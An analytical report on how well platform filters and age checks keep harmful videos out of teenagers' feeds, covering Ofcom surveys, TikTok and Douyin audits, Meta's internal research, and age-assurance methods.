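If *A* is 1, the ranker is neutral, as in the first table. If *A* is 5, it shows the missed videos five times as often. A platform could push *A* below 1 by demoting suspicious videos. The table gives the number of harmful videos seen per week, with the share of viewers who see at least one in brackets.

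| | Ranker avoids them (*A* = 0.2) | Neutral (*A* = 1) | Ranker favours them (*A* = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate filter | 0.43 (35%) | 2.2 (88%) | 10.7 (almost all) |
| Strict filter | 0.07 (7%) | 0.35 (30%) | 1.8 (83%) |

The moderate filter removes less than a quarter of the original 14 exposures when the ranker favours the videos the filter misses. But when the ranker avoids those videos, the moderate filter does nearly as well as the strict filter with a neutral ranker, and it blocks far fewer harmless videos. This supports the campaigners' emphasis on design, because a company can improve its results substantially by changing what its ranker rewards, even if its classifier gets no better.

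### Videos are plentiful

The best defense of the full argument is that a feed needs very few videos. The strict filter would hide from teenagers about 83 million of TikTok's roughly 400 million daily uploads, including 79 million harmless ones, but it would leave about 317 million. Even if TikTok hid 99% of its uploads, it would still have 4 million new videos a day for a teenager who watches 200.

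In its letter to Ofcom, YouTube argues that children need personalised recommendations to find their way around its more than 20 billion videos. The same figure supports strict filtering, because if YouTube hid nine-tenths of its library from children, more than 2 billion videos would remain.

This makes false positives a much smaller obstacle than they are for removal. When a platform wrongly leaves a video out of teenagers' feeds, a teenager gets the next one on the list. If the filter removes a fifth of the candidates at random, the platform can fill 200 places from the top 250. The videos ranked 201 to 250 will usually score nearly as well as the ones they replace, so most viewers would hardly notice. Masnick's 350,000 daily mistakes would matter less if most of them only swapped one video for another that scored nearly as well.

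The argument is strong for entertainment. It is weaker for videos without close substitutes, which a filter is most likely to block by mistake. Suppose harmless videos about food, fitness and mental health make up a quarter of the pool, and all the strict filter's false positives fall among them. The filter would hide 79% of these videos from teenagers and leave dance clips untouched. A teenager looking for advice on recovery could lose most of the useful videos, even though the feed would be just as full.

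News is also hard to replace. *Unintended consequences of the Online Safety Act for lawful participation*, Irandoost and Parry's evidence to the Lords committee, describes several doubtful restrictions that BBC Verify found soon after Britain's child-safety duties took effect in July 2025. X restricted a video of a man searching rubble in Gaza for his family, although it showed no bodies or graphic images. It also restricted a parliamentary speech about grooming gangs, although anyone could watch the speech on Parliament's own site. X removed the warning from the Gaza video after BBC Verify got in touch, but most creators don't have a broadcaster to contact the platform for them.

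False positives harm creators more than viewers, who can replace a missing fitness video with another. A creator whose subject resembles a harmful one may lose nearly all of their teenage audience, perhaps without knowing why, and can't replace it. Whether this is fair depends partly on values. Someone who thinks no creator is entitled to a place in a 13-year-old's feed will accept far more false positives than someone who thinks teenagers have a right to hear from that creator. Irandoost and Parry take the second view, drawing on an argument that freedom of expression protects people's access to information as well as their right to speak.

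Strict filtering would not ruin the feed, because there are so many other videos to recommend. But that abundance doesn't let the platform exclude harmful videos entirely, since they still reach 30% of viewers each week under the strict filter.

### Using the audience to find the videos

A platform can find clusters of harmful videos using the same matching that leads vulnerable teenagers to them. It could start with some videos that reviewers have confirmed as harmful, find others with largely the same audience, and examine those more strictly.

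This helps because harmful videos are much more common in such a cluster than in the whole pool. Suppose that 30% of the videos in the cluster are harmful, compared with 1% overall. The moderate filter's precision would be 95% in the cluster and 30% across the whole pool. The strict filter's precision would be 68% in the cluster and 5% across the pool. A platform could use the strict filter inside the cluster and the moderate one elsewhere, and most of what it hid in the cluster would be harmful.

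TikTok already checks videos again once they become popular. But a video can do harm while it still has few views, so it might be better to base the recheck on who is watching. For example, 300 views from people who also finish pro-eating disorder videos are a better reason to recheck a video than 3,000 views from a general audience.

In the formula, this would raise recall, lower *A*, or both. It would also help most where the independence assumption fails worst, since videos that repeatedly reach the same few viewers leave the clearest pattern.

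This method can't identify a harmful video by its audience until someone has watched it, so it doesn't protect a new upload's first viewers. Recovery videos may also belong to the same cluster as harmful ones, so the platform would still have to rely on the content to decide what to hide.

### Allow-lists as the limiting case

A platform that keeps making its filter stricter eventually reaches an allow-list, which keeps out every video that nobody has reviewed.

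The usual objection is scale. Tarleton Gillespie, who studies how platforms moderate content, writes in the technology magazine Logic that there is too much material for moderators to examine everything in advance. If each of TikTok's 400 million daily uploads took a minute to review, and each reviewer worked six hours a day, the company would need about 1.1 million reviewers on duty every day.

But a teenagers' feed doesn't need all of those uploads. By the same arithmetic, about 280 people could review 100,000 videos a day, which is 500 times as many as one teenager watches. TikTok would need more than that to cover different languages and interests, but a large company could easily afford it. The objection is therefore much weaker for a feed restricted to children than for a whole platform, where it is decisive.

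The range of videos would shrink. Reviewers would probably start with established creators and popular subjects, so videos from new creators, in languages with few speakers, or about unusual interests would wait longest for review. Topical videos might arrive late. A teenager's feed would be safe but somewhat generic, with much less of the personal matching that makes TikTok attractive.

Reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose they check only videos that have passed the strict filter, and miss a tenth of the harmful ones that remain. A teenager would see about 0.035 harmful videos a week, and around 3.5% of viewers would see at least one. That is a good result, though not zero, and the estimate is optimistic because a harmful video that the classifier missed may well be ambiguous enough that reviewers disagree about it.

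YouTube Kids, an app for children up to 12, is a partial example of a restricted supply. YouTube calls its content "carefully curated" and uses published quality principles to help decide what to include, though this doesn't necessarily mean that a person has approved each video. Ofcom notes that children's exposure to harmful content was much lower on YouTube Kids than on YouTube. Some of that difference must come from the younger audience, who use the app differently and are less likely to look for mature subjects. Still, it fits the expectation that a restricted supply protects children better than a filter on an open one.

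Some of the sceptics' objections don't depend on accuracy. *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale*, an article in *Big Data & Society*, argues that even if platforms could automate moderation effectively, it isn't clear that they should. An allow-list strengthens this concern, because the company would then decide what a teenager may see as well as what to block.

### Fewer, no runs, or none at all

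The argument from control works if the goal is to reduce exposure. A platform that can steer its feeds can make a category much rarer in them, even with classifiers that make many mistakes. Because there are plenty of other videos to recommend, it can also filter children's feeds more strictly than it could justify when removing videos from the platform. A company that has barely reduced a category therefore can't use the fact that no filter is perfect as an excuse.

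The argument also supports preventing *runs of similar videos*, which is easier than excluding a category because a run requires several misses close together, not just one. If 20% of the videos available to a teenager were about extreme dieting, then with no filter and a random order, one such video would directly follow another about 56 times a week. The moderate filter would let through about 52 dieting videos a week, far too many for exclusion, but one would directly follow another only about twice. Runs of three would fall from about 11 a week to one every 14 weeks.

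These figures again assume that misses are independent. If the classifier doesn't recognise a new trend, it may miss every video in a run. The platform can still space videos out by sound, creator or audience. YouTube told Ofcom that its repetition limit extends beyond the published categories to "more nuanced or mature themes" that may be harmful if teenagers watch them repeatedly.

Being able to steer an open feed does not imply being able to exclude a category from it entirely. The company would have to catch nearly every video in a category whose members keep changing and whose boundary people dispute. It would have to do this for every viewer, including the few to whom its ranker shows most of the videos the filter misses. An allow-list, which admits only approved videos, would get much closer, but it would replace the feed teenagers use now with a different and much smaller service.

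## What happened when platforms filtered feeds for teenagers?

The best test of a filter for teenagers would compare what teenagers see with it on and with it off. Only the platforms can run that test, so outsiders use substitutes. Some ask children, before and after a change, what they remember seeing. Others run a test-account audit, in which accounts pose as users of different ages and the researchers record what the feed shows each one. If a platform filters by age, the accounts registered as children should get less of the material it restricts to adults.

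So far, surveys have found no clear fall in the share of British children who recall seeing harmful content. Audits have found fewer adult-only videos in some children's feeds, but they have also found that platforms sometimes showed more harmful videos to accounts registered as children than to accounts registered as adults.

### The settings for teenagers

Instagram puts everyone it believes to be under 18 into a "13+" content setting by default. Meta announced the setting in October 2025 and based it on film ratings. Under it, Instagram hides or stops recommending posts that contain strong language, show some risky stunts, or could encourage harmful behaviour, such as those showing drug paraphernalia. Teenagers need a parent's permission to loosen the setting, and parents can choose a stricter one. Meta has since extended the 13+ setting to Facebook.

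When Meta announced the setting, it acknowledged that teenagers would still occasionally see something suggestive or hear strong language, as they might in a film for their age.

TikTok's Content Levels keeps individual videos with mature themes away from under-18s, and YouTube combines age restrictions with its repetition limits. These settings protect only users the platform believes to be children.

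The settings also come on top of rules that apply to everyone. TikTok is supposed to keep videos that promote self-harm out of adults' feeds too, so comparing a child's account with an adult's shows only what the age limits add, not how well TikTok enforces that rule.

### What British children remember seeing

Britain's child-safety duties took effect on 25 July 2025. Ofcom surveys children aged 11 to 17 twice a year, recruiting them through an online panel. Its report *Children's Online Experiences* (2026) covers 1,396 children surveyed in spring 2025 and 1,625 surveyed that November and December.

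| Recalled in the previous four weeks | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anything on Ofcom's list of harmful content | 70% | 73% |
| Pornography, or content about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders | 30% | 31% |
| Bullying | 58% | 62% |
| Anything inappropriate that left them upset, scared or uncomfortable | 29% | 24% |

The share who recalled something on the list was no lower than before the duties. If both samples were random, the margin of error for the change would be about three percentage points either way, so the true change could be anything from roughly zero to a rise of six points, which makes a large fall unlikely.

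The last row of the table suggests the opposite. Ofcom asked that question without prompting the children with a list. Ofcom says the most extreme content may have become rarer, but warns that children may misremember what they saw and how they felt. Both results could be right, because the list includes many things that children see without being upset.

The list is also broad. Eating disorders were the most commonly recalled subject in the table's second row, at 23%. A child could give that answer after seeing someone who has an eating disorder, or after seeing extreme eating or exercise. A child who had watched only recovery videos might therefore say yes. Ofcom wants platforms to keep genuine recovery information available, so the figure could stay high even if a platform filtered exactly as the law intends.

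Ofcom asked each child who had seen harmful content how they came across one instance of it. In late 2025, 35% of them said they had come across it while scrolling their feed, compared with 37% in the spring. That is about a quarter of all 11- to 17-year-olds. The share who saw any harmful content in a feed is probably higher, since each child answered about only one instance.

Feeds accounted for 57% of the instances on TikTok and 51% on Instagram, but only 24% on YouTube. The share of children who had come across harmful content in someone's comments rose from 14% to 21%. A filter that checks only the video would miss that content.

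The total was stable, but the shares for individual platforms also changed. Among children who had seen the kinds of content in the table's second row, the share who named TikTok as a source rose from 35% to 42%. The share who named YouTube fell from 32% to 25%, and Facebook's fell from 30% to 23%. Among all the children surveyed, the share who had seen such content and named TikTok rose from about 10% to 13%, while YouTube's share fell from about 10% to 8%. Children may have moved their viewing from YouTube to TikTok, so these changes don't necessarily mean that TikTok's filters got worse or YouTube's got better.

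Among 11- and 12-year-olds who had seen harmful content anywhere, 17% named YouTube Kids as a source, up from 8%, even though the app restricts which videos it offers. By comparison, 46% named TikTok.

The survey reveals little about Instagram's 13+ setting, because Meta was still introducing it when Ofcom questioned the second group of children.

### How often children see harmful content

Ofcom counts a child who saw one harmful video in four weeks the same way as a child who saw fifty. Its result would therefore hardly change if a filter removed most harmful videos but most children still saw a few, or if children who already see some began to see many more.

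Ofcom acknowledges that it can't distinguish one-off from persistent exposure and is considering how to do so in future surveys. Children recalled an average of nearly five types of harmful content both before and after the duties took effect. This makes a dramatic improvement less likely, but a child could see each type much less often and still recall the same number.

There is also no comparison group, because the duties covered all British children at once. Exposure might have risen without them.

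Ofcom's *Report on content harmful to children* (2026), published in October, is the first of the reports that the Online Safety Act requires at least every three years. In its *Call for evidence* (2026), Ofcom had asked for information about both the quantity and the prevalence of harmful content. According to EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026), the report found no significant change in the share of children exposed during the first nine months of the duties. This figure, too, measures how many children saw harmful content, not how often each one saw it. Ofcom also found no new evidence that the effects on children had become more or less severe.

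Ofcom found that personalised feeds were a common route to several types of harmful content, but did not establish that they were the reason the overall share stayed the same. It also recommended adding body stigma and depression content to the Act's list of priority content, from which platforms must protect children. In the late 2025 survey, 41% of children recalled seeing body stigma content and 24% recalled depressive content. Ofcom left both out of the 73%, so if it counts them in future, that figure could rise even if children's feeds stay the same.

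*Children’s exposure to suicide, self-harm, and eating disorder content on social media* (2026) reports a survey of 1,825 pupils aged 13 to 17 at 21 British schools. The Molly Rose Foundation, a charity that campaigns for restrictions on recommender systems, commissioned the survey, which ran in April and May 2026. Pupils were asked what they had seen on six platforms in the previous week, and how often.

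Overall, 34% had seen content that the charity classes as high-risk, compared with 37% just before the duties began, but the difference isn't statistically significant. Three of the eight kinds of high-risk content became slightly less common: content that makes suicidal thoughts seem normal or appealing, content that does the same for depression, and content that shows self-harm.

Among pupils who had seen a given kind of high-risk content, between 10% and 22% had seen it at least ten times in the week on a single platform. The 22% figure was for content that encourages suicide. About 5% of all pupils had seen such content, so those who saw it ten or more times made up about 1% of the sample, or roughly 20 pupils. A survey that recorded only whether children had seen any would group these pupils with the other 70 or so who saw it less often, even though the pupils who saw it most are the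 ones who most need a filter.

Pupils also saw a lot of milder material. Of those who had seen content promoting eating disorders, 38% had also seen, ten or more times, content that makes being slim look desirable. A platform that removed only content promoting eating disorders would leave much of what these pupils watch in place.

The charity's results about TikTok and feeds agree with Ofcom's. Three-quarters of the pupils who had seen high-risk content had seen it on TikTok, more than three times as many as on Instagram. About 60% of the pupils who had seen potentially harmful content had seen it in suggested feeds.

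But the two surveys differ on whether girls see more of this content than boys. The Molly Rose Foundation found that 47% of girls had seen high-risk content, compared with 23% of boys, while Ofcom found similar rates for girls and boys for suicide, self-harm and eating disorder content. The foundation surveyed pupils in class, and it argues that children on a panel may answer differently if a parent is watching. The two organisations also asked about different content. A gap this large suggests that the method strongly affects the answers, so comparing the same survey over time is safer than comparing one survey with another.

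Children can't report the harmless videos a filter kept from them, because they never saw them. A survey could find that children see less harmful content simply because a platform blocks a lot of content of every kind. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that Ofcom is concerned about "over moderation" making harmless content inaccessible to children, and intends to raise it with the companies involved.

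### TikTok accounts aged 13 to 40

An audit doesn't rely on people's memory, because software records every video. Saffari and Pierri ran 36 TikTok accounts in France, Italy and Sweden, with three in each country for each of the ages 13, 16, 19 and 40. They collected 36,971 videos in two rounds. In the first, around New Year 2026, the accounts only scrolled through their feeds. In the second, in April, the accounts scrolled, searched for 21 keywords in the local language, and scrolled again.

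Gemini 2.5 Flash classified a sample of these videos, producing 5,227 usable labels. The table shows the share it classified as harmful when accounts only scrolled.

| | Registered age 13 | Registered age 19 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 24.5% | 22.5% |
| Italy | 27.9% | 48.6% |
| Sweden | 23.7% | 38.4% |

In every country, about a quarter of the videos shown to accounts registered as 13 counted as harmful, partly because the definition is broad. It covers 13 subjects, including alcohol and gambling, and sexually suggestive videos were the largest group overall. In Italy and Sweden, accounts registered as 13 saw much less harmful content than those registered as 19, but in France the registered age made almost no difference.

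Separating the videos TikTok restricts to adults from those it prohibits for everyone makes the comparison more informative. For the restricted subjects, such as sexually suggestive videos, alcohol and graphic content, 8.6% of what the Swedish 13-year-old accounts saw was harmful, compared with 24.5% for the 40-year-old accounts, or 65% less. In Italy, the figures were 17.2% and 26.7%, or 36% less. Each rate is based on about 150 videos at most, so the Swedish difference is clearly larger than chance would produce, while the Italian one is borderline.

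These differences are the closest the audit comes to measuring the age filter's effect. They suggest that TikTok made adult-only material considerably rarer for Swedish 13-year-olds without eliminating it. But differences in taste could also contribute, since a recommender system may show a 13-year-old fewer such videos because other 13-year-olds don't watch them.

The younger accounts were no better protected from videos that TikTok prohibits for everyone. These videos made up 15.1% of the Swedish 13-year-olds' feeds, the highest rate for any account group. An age setting that only adds restrictions to the general rules would not be expected to reduce this share.

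All of these figures depend on Gemini's labels, which matched human labels with a kappa of only 0.42. The model's errors make a filter look weaker than it is. If *p* is the true share of harmful videos, *R* the model's recall and *F* its false positive rate, then:

Measured share = *F* + *p*(*R* − *F*)

Suppose *R* is 65% and *F* is 22%, which would give a kappa of about 0.42 if a third of the videos were harmful. A child's feed with 10% harmful videos would then appear to have 26%, and an adult's feed with 40% would appear to have 39%. The adult's feed would seem to have only one and a half times as much harmful material as the child's, when it actually has four times as much.

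The errors also differ between countries. When Saffari and Pierri corrected for them, the overall rate for the French 40-year-old accounts rose from at most 32% to about 49%. The split between restricted and prohibited subjects is even less certain, because the model and the human annotators assigned the same main subject to only 29% of videos, or 54% counting second choices.

Searching removed most of the difference between ages. Between 35% and 56% of search results were harmful, and 13-year-olds received almost as much adult-only material as adults did. It made up 24–35% of their results, and TikTok showed no block or warning. Some of the keywords referred directly to sex or gambling, so harmful results were to be expected, but others, such as "trend" and "natural disaster", were ordinary. The same keywords may also lead to the same small pool of videos at any age, but an effective age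 filter would have removed the adult-only ones for children.

After the searches, the feeds returned to roughly their earlier level of harmful content. This is only partly reassuring, because the accounts paused for just half a second to a second between scrolls, and a teenager who watched the results to the end would give TikTok a much stronger signal. Amnesty International, whose work Saffari and Pierri cite, found that self-harm material reached new teenage accounts within hours.

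### Audits in which younger accounts fared no better

Two earlier audits found less protection for children. Eltaher and colleagues (2025) registered accounts as 13 or 18 on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, and had people judge 3,000 of the videos those accounts received. The younger accounts received harmful videos more often. When accounts only scrolled on YouTube, 15% of the videos recommended to the 13-year-old accounts were harmful, compared with about 8% for the 18-year-old accounts. Linda Xue and colleagues, including Pierri, also used accounts of different ages in an audit of TikTok. Saffari and Pierri report that this audit found enforcement did not meaningfully shield those under 18.

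One possible explanation for why a feed with an age filter would show more harm to the younger user is that the platform has little information about a new account except its age, so it shows videos that are popular with others of that age. For a 13-year-old, these might include more pranks, fights and stunts than an 18-year-old would be shown. If the filter mainly removes sexual content and alcohol, it could work as designed while the younger account was still shown more harmful videos overall.

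That would also help explain why the later audit's results differ from these. In Sweden, 13-year-olds saw less adult-only material but many videos that TikTok prohibits for everyone. An audit that combines both kinds could find a benefit, no difference or a disadvantage, depending on which kind was more common in the feeds.

Another reason for caution is that 13 and 18 are close together. An 18-year-old's feed may resemble a 17-year-old's, so a small difference doesn't necessarily mean that the filter does nothing. A 40-year-old would probably have different tastes even without a filter, so a large difference from that control wouldn't necessarily mean that the filter works. A better comparison would give accounts of different ages identical viewing histories, so that mainly the registered age could explain any difference in what they see.

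### Douyin and Kwai

China is a more extreme case. Teenagers there can choose between an ordinary feed and a much more restricted mode. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild*, studied Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, and Kwai, Kuaishou's short-video app. They used accounts that posed as teenagers of about 13, 15 and 17. Some accounts had no history, while others first liked 10–20 ordinary videos and followed 30–50 typical creators, such as those who post study tips.

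Over six months, Zhou and colleagues analysed 186,727 videos, including 168,165 from the standard feeds. Their classifier flagged 10,268 of the feed videos, or 6.11%, as potentially harmful to teenagers. Over half of the flagged videos showed minors in sexualised poses or dances, and 17% showed life-threatening stunts. Another 3.8% showed self-injury or extreme body modification, which is about one in every 440 videos in the feed.

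The classifier was 94% accurate on a balanced test set, but harmful videos are much rarer in a feed. It caught 92% of the harmful test videos and wrongly flagged 3.43% of the harmless ones. Rearranging the formula from the TikTok audit gives an estimate of the true share:

*p* = (measured share − *F*) / (*R* − *F*) = (6.11 − 3.43) / (92 − 3.43) ≈ 3%

If the classifier made errors at the same rate on the feeds, about half of the videos it flagged as potentially harmful would be false positives. This estimate is very rough because the 3.43% error rate comes from just 6 errors on 175 harmless videos. With a sample that small, the true share of harmful videos could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 5%.

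The classifier may also have done better on real feeds than on its test. Zhou and colleagues report that a government crackdown in 2025 reduced the share of potentially harmful videos by over 75%. A crackdown would not remove false positives. If they had made up 3.43% of the feed throughout, the measured share would have had to start at 13.7% or more to fall by 75%. So either harmful videos were much more common before the crackdown, or the false positive rate was lower than in the test.

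The crackdown is also good evidence that the platforms could make this material much rarer when the government pressed them to. But up to 96% of the potentially harmful videos the researchers found were still accessible a month later. Some creators disguise their videos, for example by calling self-harm "dimple art" or by adding visual noise that interferes with classifiers.

Among the teenage accounts, age made little difference to exposure in the ordinary feeds, so a 14-year-old seems to have had no more protection than a 17-year-old. Behaviour mattered more than age. After an account viewed the comments on harmful videos, harmful recommendations rose by 50% within 24 hours, even though it had not liked or posted anything. The study included no adult accounts, so it can't measure what the companies filter out for teenagers in general.

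Youth Mode, the restricted option on both apps, blocked all of the potentially harmful videos in the researchers' test. It replaces the ordinary feed with a selected pool of videos, so it is closer to an allow-list than to a filter. A perfect test result does not rule out occasional misses. If a test of 1,000 videos found no harmful ones, for example, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or about four a week for a teenager who watches 200 videos a day. Even that rate would be far lower than in any of the ordinary feeds.

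Zhou and colleagues surveyed 683 Chinese adolescents aged 12 to 17 and found that only 30–41% used Youth Mode. The others mainly thought it was unnecessary or too restrictive. If users and non-users would otherwise see the same amount of harmful material, a Youth Mode that blocked all of it would reduce teenagers' total exposure by only 30–41%. The real reduction could well be smaller, since teenagers who seek out risky videos are probably the least likely to turn it on.

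Instagram did the opposite and applied a milder restriction to every teenager by default. A default that removed half of the harmful videos for everyone would reduce total exposure more than a mode that removed all of them but was used by 41%. But the default would leave every teenager with some exposure, whereas the stricter mode would fully protect those who used it.

### What Meta knows about its own users

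Test accounts lack the friends, moods and long histories that real teenagers have, and only the platforms can easily connect what real teenagers see with how they feel. Meta did this in an internal study that Reuters reported in October 2025. Among teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, "eating disorder adjacent" posts made up 10.5% of what they saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers.

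The average share across all 1,149 teenagers would be about 4.7%. A filter could reduce that average to 3.3% by halving the share for the 926 less vulnerable teenagers while leaving the other 223 at just over 10%. Another filter could reach the same average by cutting the vulnerable group's share to 3.3% and changing nothing for the rest. If a company published only the average, the two filters would look equally good.

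Meta collected this data during and after the 2023–24 school year, before it introduced Instagram's Teen Accounts or the 13+ setting. The study therefore describes the problem that the current settings are supposed to address, but can't show whether they work. Meta told Reuters that the research reflected its commitment to understanding young people's experiences, and pointed to its plan to match teenagers' content to film ratings.

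Whether that plan helps vulnerable teenagers depends on which posts Meta's software can now detect. If the 13+ setting relied on the tools that missed 98.5% of the sensitive content in the study, it would filter out very little of this material. It may work better if it uses the new classifier that Meta had started building.

Meta could test the 13+ setting by repeating the study with teenagers who use it. It would need the same survey questions, the same definition of the posts and a new sample of what each teenager saw. The most useful result would be the share of these posts among all those seen by the teenagers who feel worst about their bodies. Meta could also introduce a stricter version of the setting for a random half of teenagers first, which would separate the filter's effect from changes in fashion, in what creators post and in who uses Instagram.

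## Can a platform tell which viewers are children?

If Instagram takes a 14-year-old for an adult, the child gets an adult's feed, however good the classifier is.

Suppose a platform identifies 80% of the children who use it, and its filter catches 85% of the harmful videos that would otherwise reach them. Then:

Share of exposures removed = share of children identified × recall = 0.80 × 0.85 = 68%

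If a platform identifies 80% of children and filters only their feeds, a filter that catches 85% of harmful videos would remove about 68% of those recommended to children. Raising the filter's recall to 98% would bring the total to 78%, and even a perfect filter would remove only 80%. Identifying 95% of children with the original filter would bring it to 81%. A company whose filter has stopped improving may therefore gain more from better age checks.

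The 68% is an average across the children the platform identifies and those it misses. In the earlier example, where a teenager would see 14 harmful videos a week without a filter, the identified children now see about two and the missed children still see all 14. The calculation also assumes that, without a filter, the missed children would see no more harmful videos than the rest. They may see more, because some children claim to be adults in order to reach adult material. If they would see three times as many, the filter removes only 49% of exposures.

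### Asking for a date of birth

With self-declaration, the user types in a date of birth and the platform accepts it. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (July 2026) classes this as a method that cannot be "highly effective", the standard in British law.

In March, Ofcom (2026) told six services, including TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, to enforce their minimum ages with highly effective checks. Most large platforms set that age at 13, yet 84% of 8- to 12-year-olds used at least one of five large services. Some of this use is allowed, because YouTube lets parents set up supervised accounts for younger children, so the 84% is not an error rate for self-declaration. It still suggests that asking for a date of birth keeps few children out.

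### Guessing from behaviour

Four of the nine social media services in Ofcom's review rely first on age inference, which estimates a user's age from behaviour and account data. The user declares an age, and the company's model then keeps re-estimating it. If the model is unsure, or the user tries to open restricted content or change their stated age, the service may ask for a face scan, a document or another check.

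Most users never notice age inference, which is part of its appeal. Its drawback is that it works only after a child has signed up and used the service for a while, so Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) rules it out for enforcing a minimum age. A teen filter has a milder form of the same problem, since a child who claims to be 18 could get an adult's feed until the model identifies them as a child. Ofcom expects platforms to prevent this by protecting everyone they have not yet established to be an adult, whatever age the person declared.

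Estimating viewers' ages from what they watch may work worst for some of the children who most need a filter. A model that does this is more likely to classify a 15-year-old as an adult if the teenager mostly watches what adults watch.

Ofcom judged the four models by comparing the number of users each service applied its child protections to with Ofcom's own estimate of how many children used the service. In some cases the service's number was consistently lower, and Ofcom concluded that some services may have failed to detect a significant proportion of their child users.

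This comparison tests the models only indirectly, and it can make them look worse or better than they are. Ofcom's estimates included people who watch without logging in, while the services mostly counted accounts, so part of the gap may not come from errors in the models. Two of the four services said they restrict sensitive content for everyone who is logged out. The counts can also match when a model is wrong about individuals. If a service mistakes 300,000 adults for children and 300,000 children for adults, its total will be exactly right.

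### The investigation of TikTok

On 16 July 2026, alongside the review, Ofcom announced a formal investigation of TikTok. Ofcom's *Investigation into TikTok's compliance with duties to protect children* (2026) bases the investigation on evidence that children were seeing harmful content on TikTok and on the review's doubts about inference models such as TikTok's. Opening the case doesn't mean that Ofcom has found a breach. The regulator can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It expected to spend at least three months gathering and analysing evidence, and promised an update in October.

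TikTok said it was confident that it met its obligations and described its inference technology as "in line with major industry peers", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *TikTok's child safety measures* (2026). Three other services in the review did also rely on inference, but Ofcom has doubts about some of those peers too. In *Age checks helping make online experiences safer for UK children* (2026), Ofcom tells companies that use inference to meet their child-protection duties to switch to another method without delay, or to prove that their current one is highly effective.

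### Estimating age from a face

Facial age estimation predicts a person's age from a photo or video frame without trying to identify them. The user looks into the camera, and the platform compares the estimated age with a threshold. A good system also includes liveness detection, which makes it harder for a child to pass as an adult by holding up a picture of one.

*Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the American standards agency NIST recorded a mean error of 3.08 years in such estimates. An error of that size matters a great deal for a 17-year-old, though hardly at all for a 40-year-old. Platforms can compensate by setting a challenge age above the legal age and requiring anyone who looks younger than the challenge age to pass a second check, such as showing a document.

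The table shows how this might work for a service trying to identify adults. It assumes that the estimates form a bell curve around the person's true age, with an average error of 3.08 years at every age. Real systems differ, so the figures are only illustrative.

| Challenge age | 15-year-olds passed as adults | 17-year-olds passed as adults | 20-year-olds sent to a second check | 25-year-olds sent to a second check | 30-year-olds sent to a second check |
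|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 (no margin) | 22% | 40% | 30% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 21 | 6% | 15% | 60% | 15% | 1% |
| 25 | 0.5% | 2% | 90% | 50% | 10% |

With no margin for error, the software would pass two in five 17-year-olds as adults. Requiring a second check for anyone it estimates to be under 25 would stop nearly all of them, but nine in ten 20-year-olds and half of 25-year-olds would also need that check. A video classifier's threshold involves the same trade-off, except that here an adult can correct the error by showing a document.

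Many companies had chosen lenient age checks. Five social media services in Ofcom's review checked a user's age only when the user tried to open adult material. All five offered facial age estimation, and four used it without a challenge age.

Some children appear to get past the age checks on dating apps. All four dating services in the review used facial estimation, but several didn't set a challenge age and two had no liveness detection. In December 2025, 12% of 15- to 17-year-olds who use the internet visited at least one of the three most popular dating apps, the same share as before the child-safety duties began. The December figure comes from only 118 teenagers, and a visit doesn't prove that the teenager got past the check. But visitors spent an average of one to four hours on each app that month, which suggests that some did.

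The services later identified fewer than 0.04% of the users who had completed a check as under 18. Given the teenagers' visits, the figure may be low because the services rarely notice a child who has got in, not because the checks are almost perfect. The apps have since begun adding challenge ages and liveness detection.

### Documents, banks and phones

Photo ID matching compares a passport or driving licence with a live image of the person. If the document is genuine and belongs to the person showing it, its exact date of birth lets the check tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old, which a face scan can't do. Banks can also confirm a customer's age from their records, and a digital identity service can verify someone once and then confirm their age to other companies.

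The usual problem with these methods is that some people lack the records. This will matter more in Britain from spring 2027, when the government plans to ban under-16s from ten of the largest platforms. Ofcom's *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026), published in October to prepare for the ban, lists four acceptable methods: photo ID matching, digital identity services, bank checks and facial estimation. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK social media ban*, reports Ofcom's estimates that about 94% of 16- and 17-year-olds have photo ID and about 90% have a bank account. Ofcom excluded credit cards, mobile network checks and email-based checks because they can only show that someone is 18.

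Ofcom suggests that platforms back up facial age estimation with a second method. Under the assumptions in the table, a challenge age of 19 would send about 70% of 17-year-olds to that second check, although all of them are old enough to use the service. If the second check requires photo ID and 6% of them have none, about 4% of all 17-year-olds would fail both checks until they got one.

A phone's operating system or app store could also establish a user's age once and pass it on to every app. A correct age would protect a child on many services, including those with poor checks of their own, but a wrong one would also reach every app, for example when a parent gives a child an old phone still registered to an adult. Ofcom wants more innovation of this kind, notes that Apple has already acted, and plans to report by January 2027 on how effective app stores' age checks are. In a June letter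 from Ofcom, Griffiths (2026) suggested that checks at several stages may work best in the longer term because they would reduce circumvention.

No method stops every determined child. Ofcom admits this in its October assessment and will monitor how children get around the ban, according to *Ofcom sets out "highly effective" UK age checks for Under 16s* (Jackson, 2026). So far, only a small minority of British children report evading a check, though others may not admit it.

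### A year of age checks in Australia

Australia has tested age checks nationwide since December 2025, when it began requiring large platforms to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Meta removed 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts in the first year, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026).

Those accounts may belong to fewer children, since one child may have had accounts on both services or opened a new one after losing the first. The number also doesn't measure how many accounts Meta missed.

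Australia's eSafety Commissioner instead surveyed children directly, before the ban and again about three months into it. The second survey covered 803 children aged 10 to 15, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026).

| | Before the ban | March–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |

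Account-holding among children fell by about a fifth, and Deccan Chronicle's *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) reports statistically significant drops on YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok. But use fell by only about a twentieth. Subtracting the share of children who had accounts from the share who used a platform suggests that the share using one without their own account rose from about 34% to 39%.

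A platform can't apply a teenager's settings to someone who isn't logged in, so it can protect a logged-out child only by restricting what all logged-out viewers see. A child who stays on a service by claiming to be older may also lose the protections that came with the original account.

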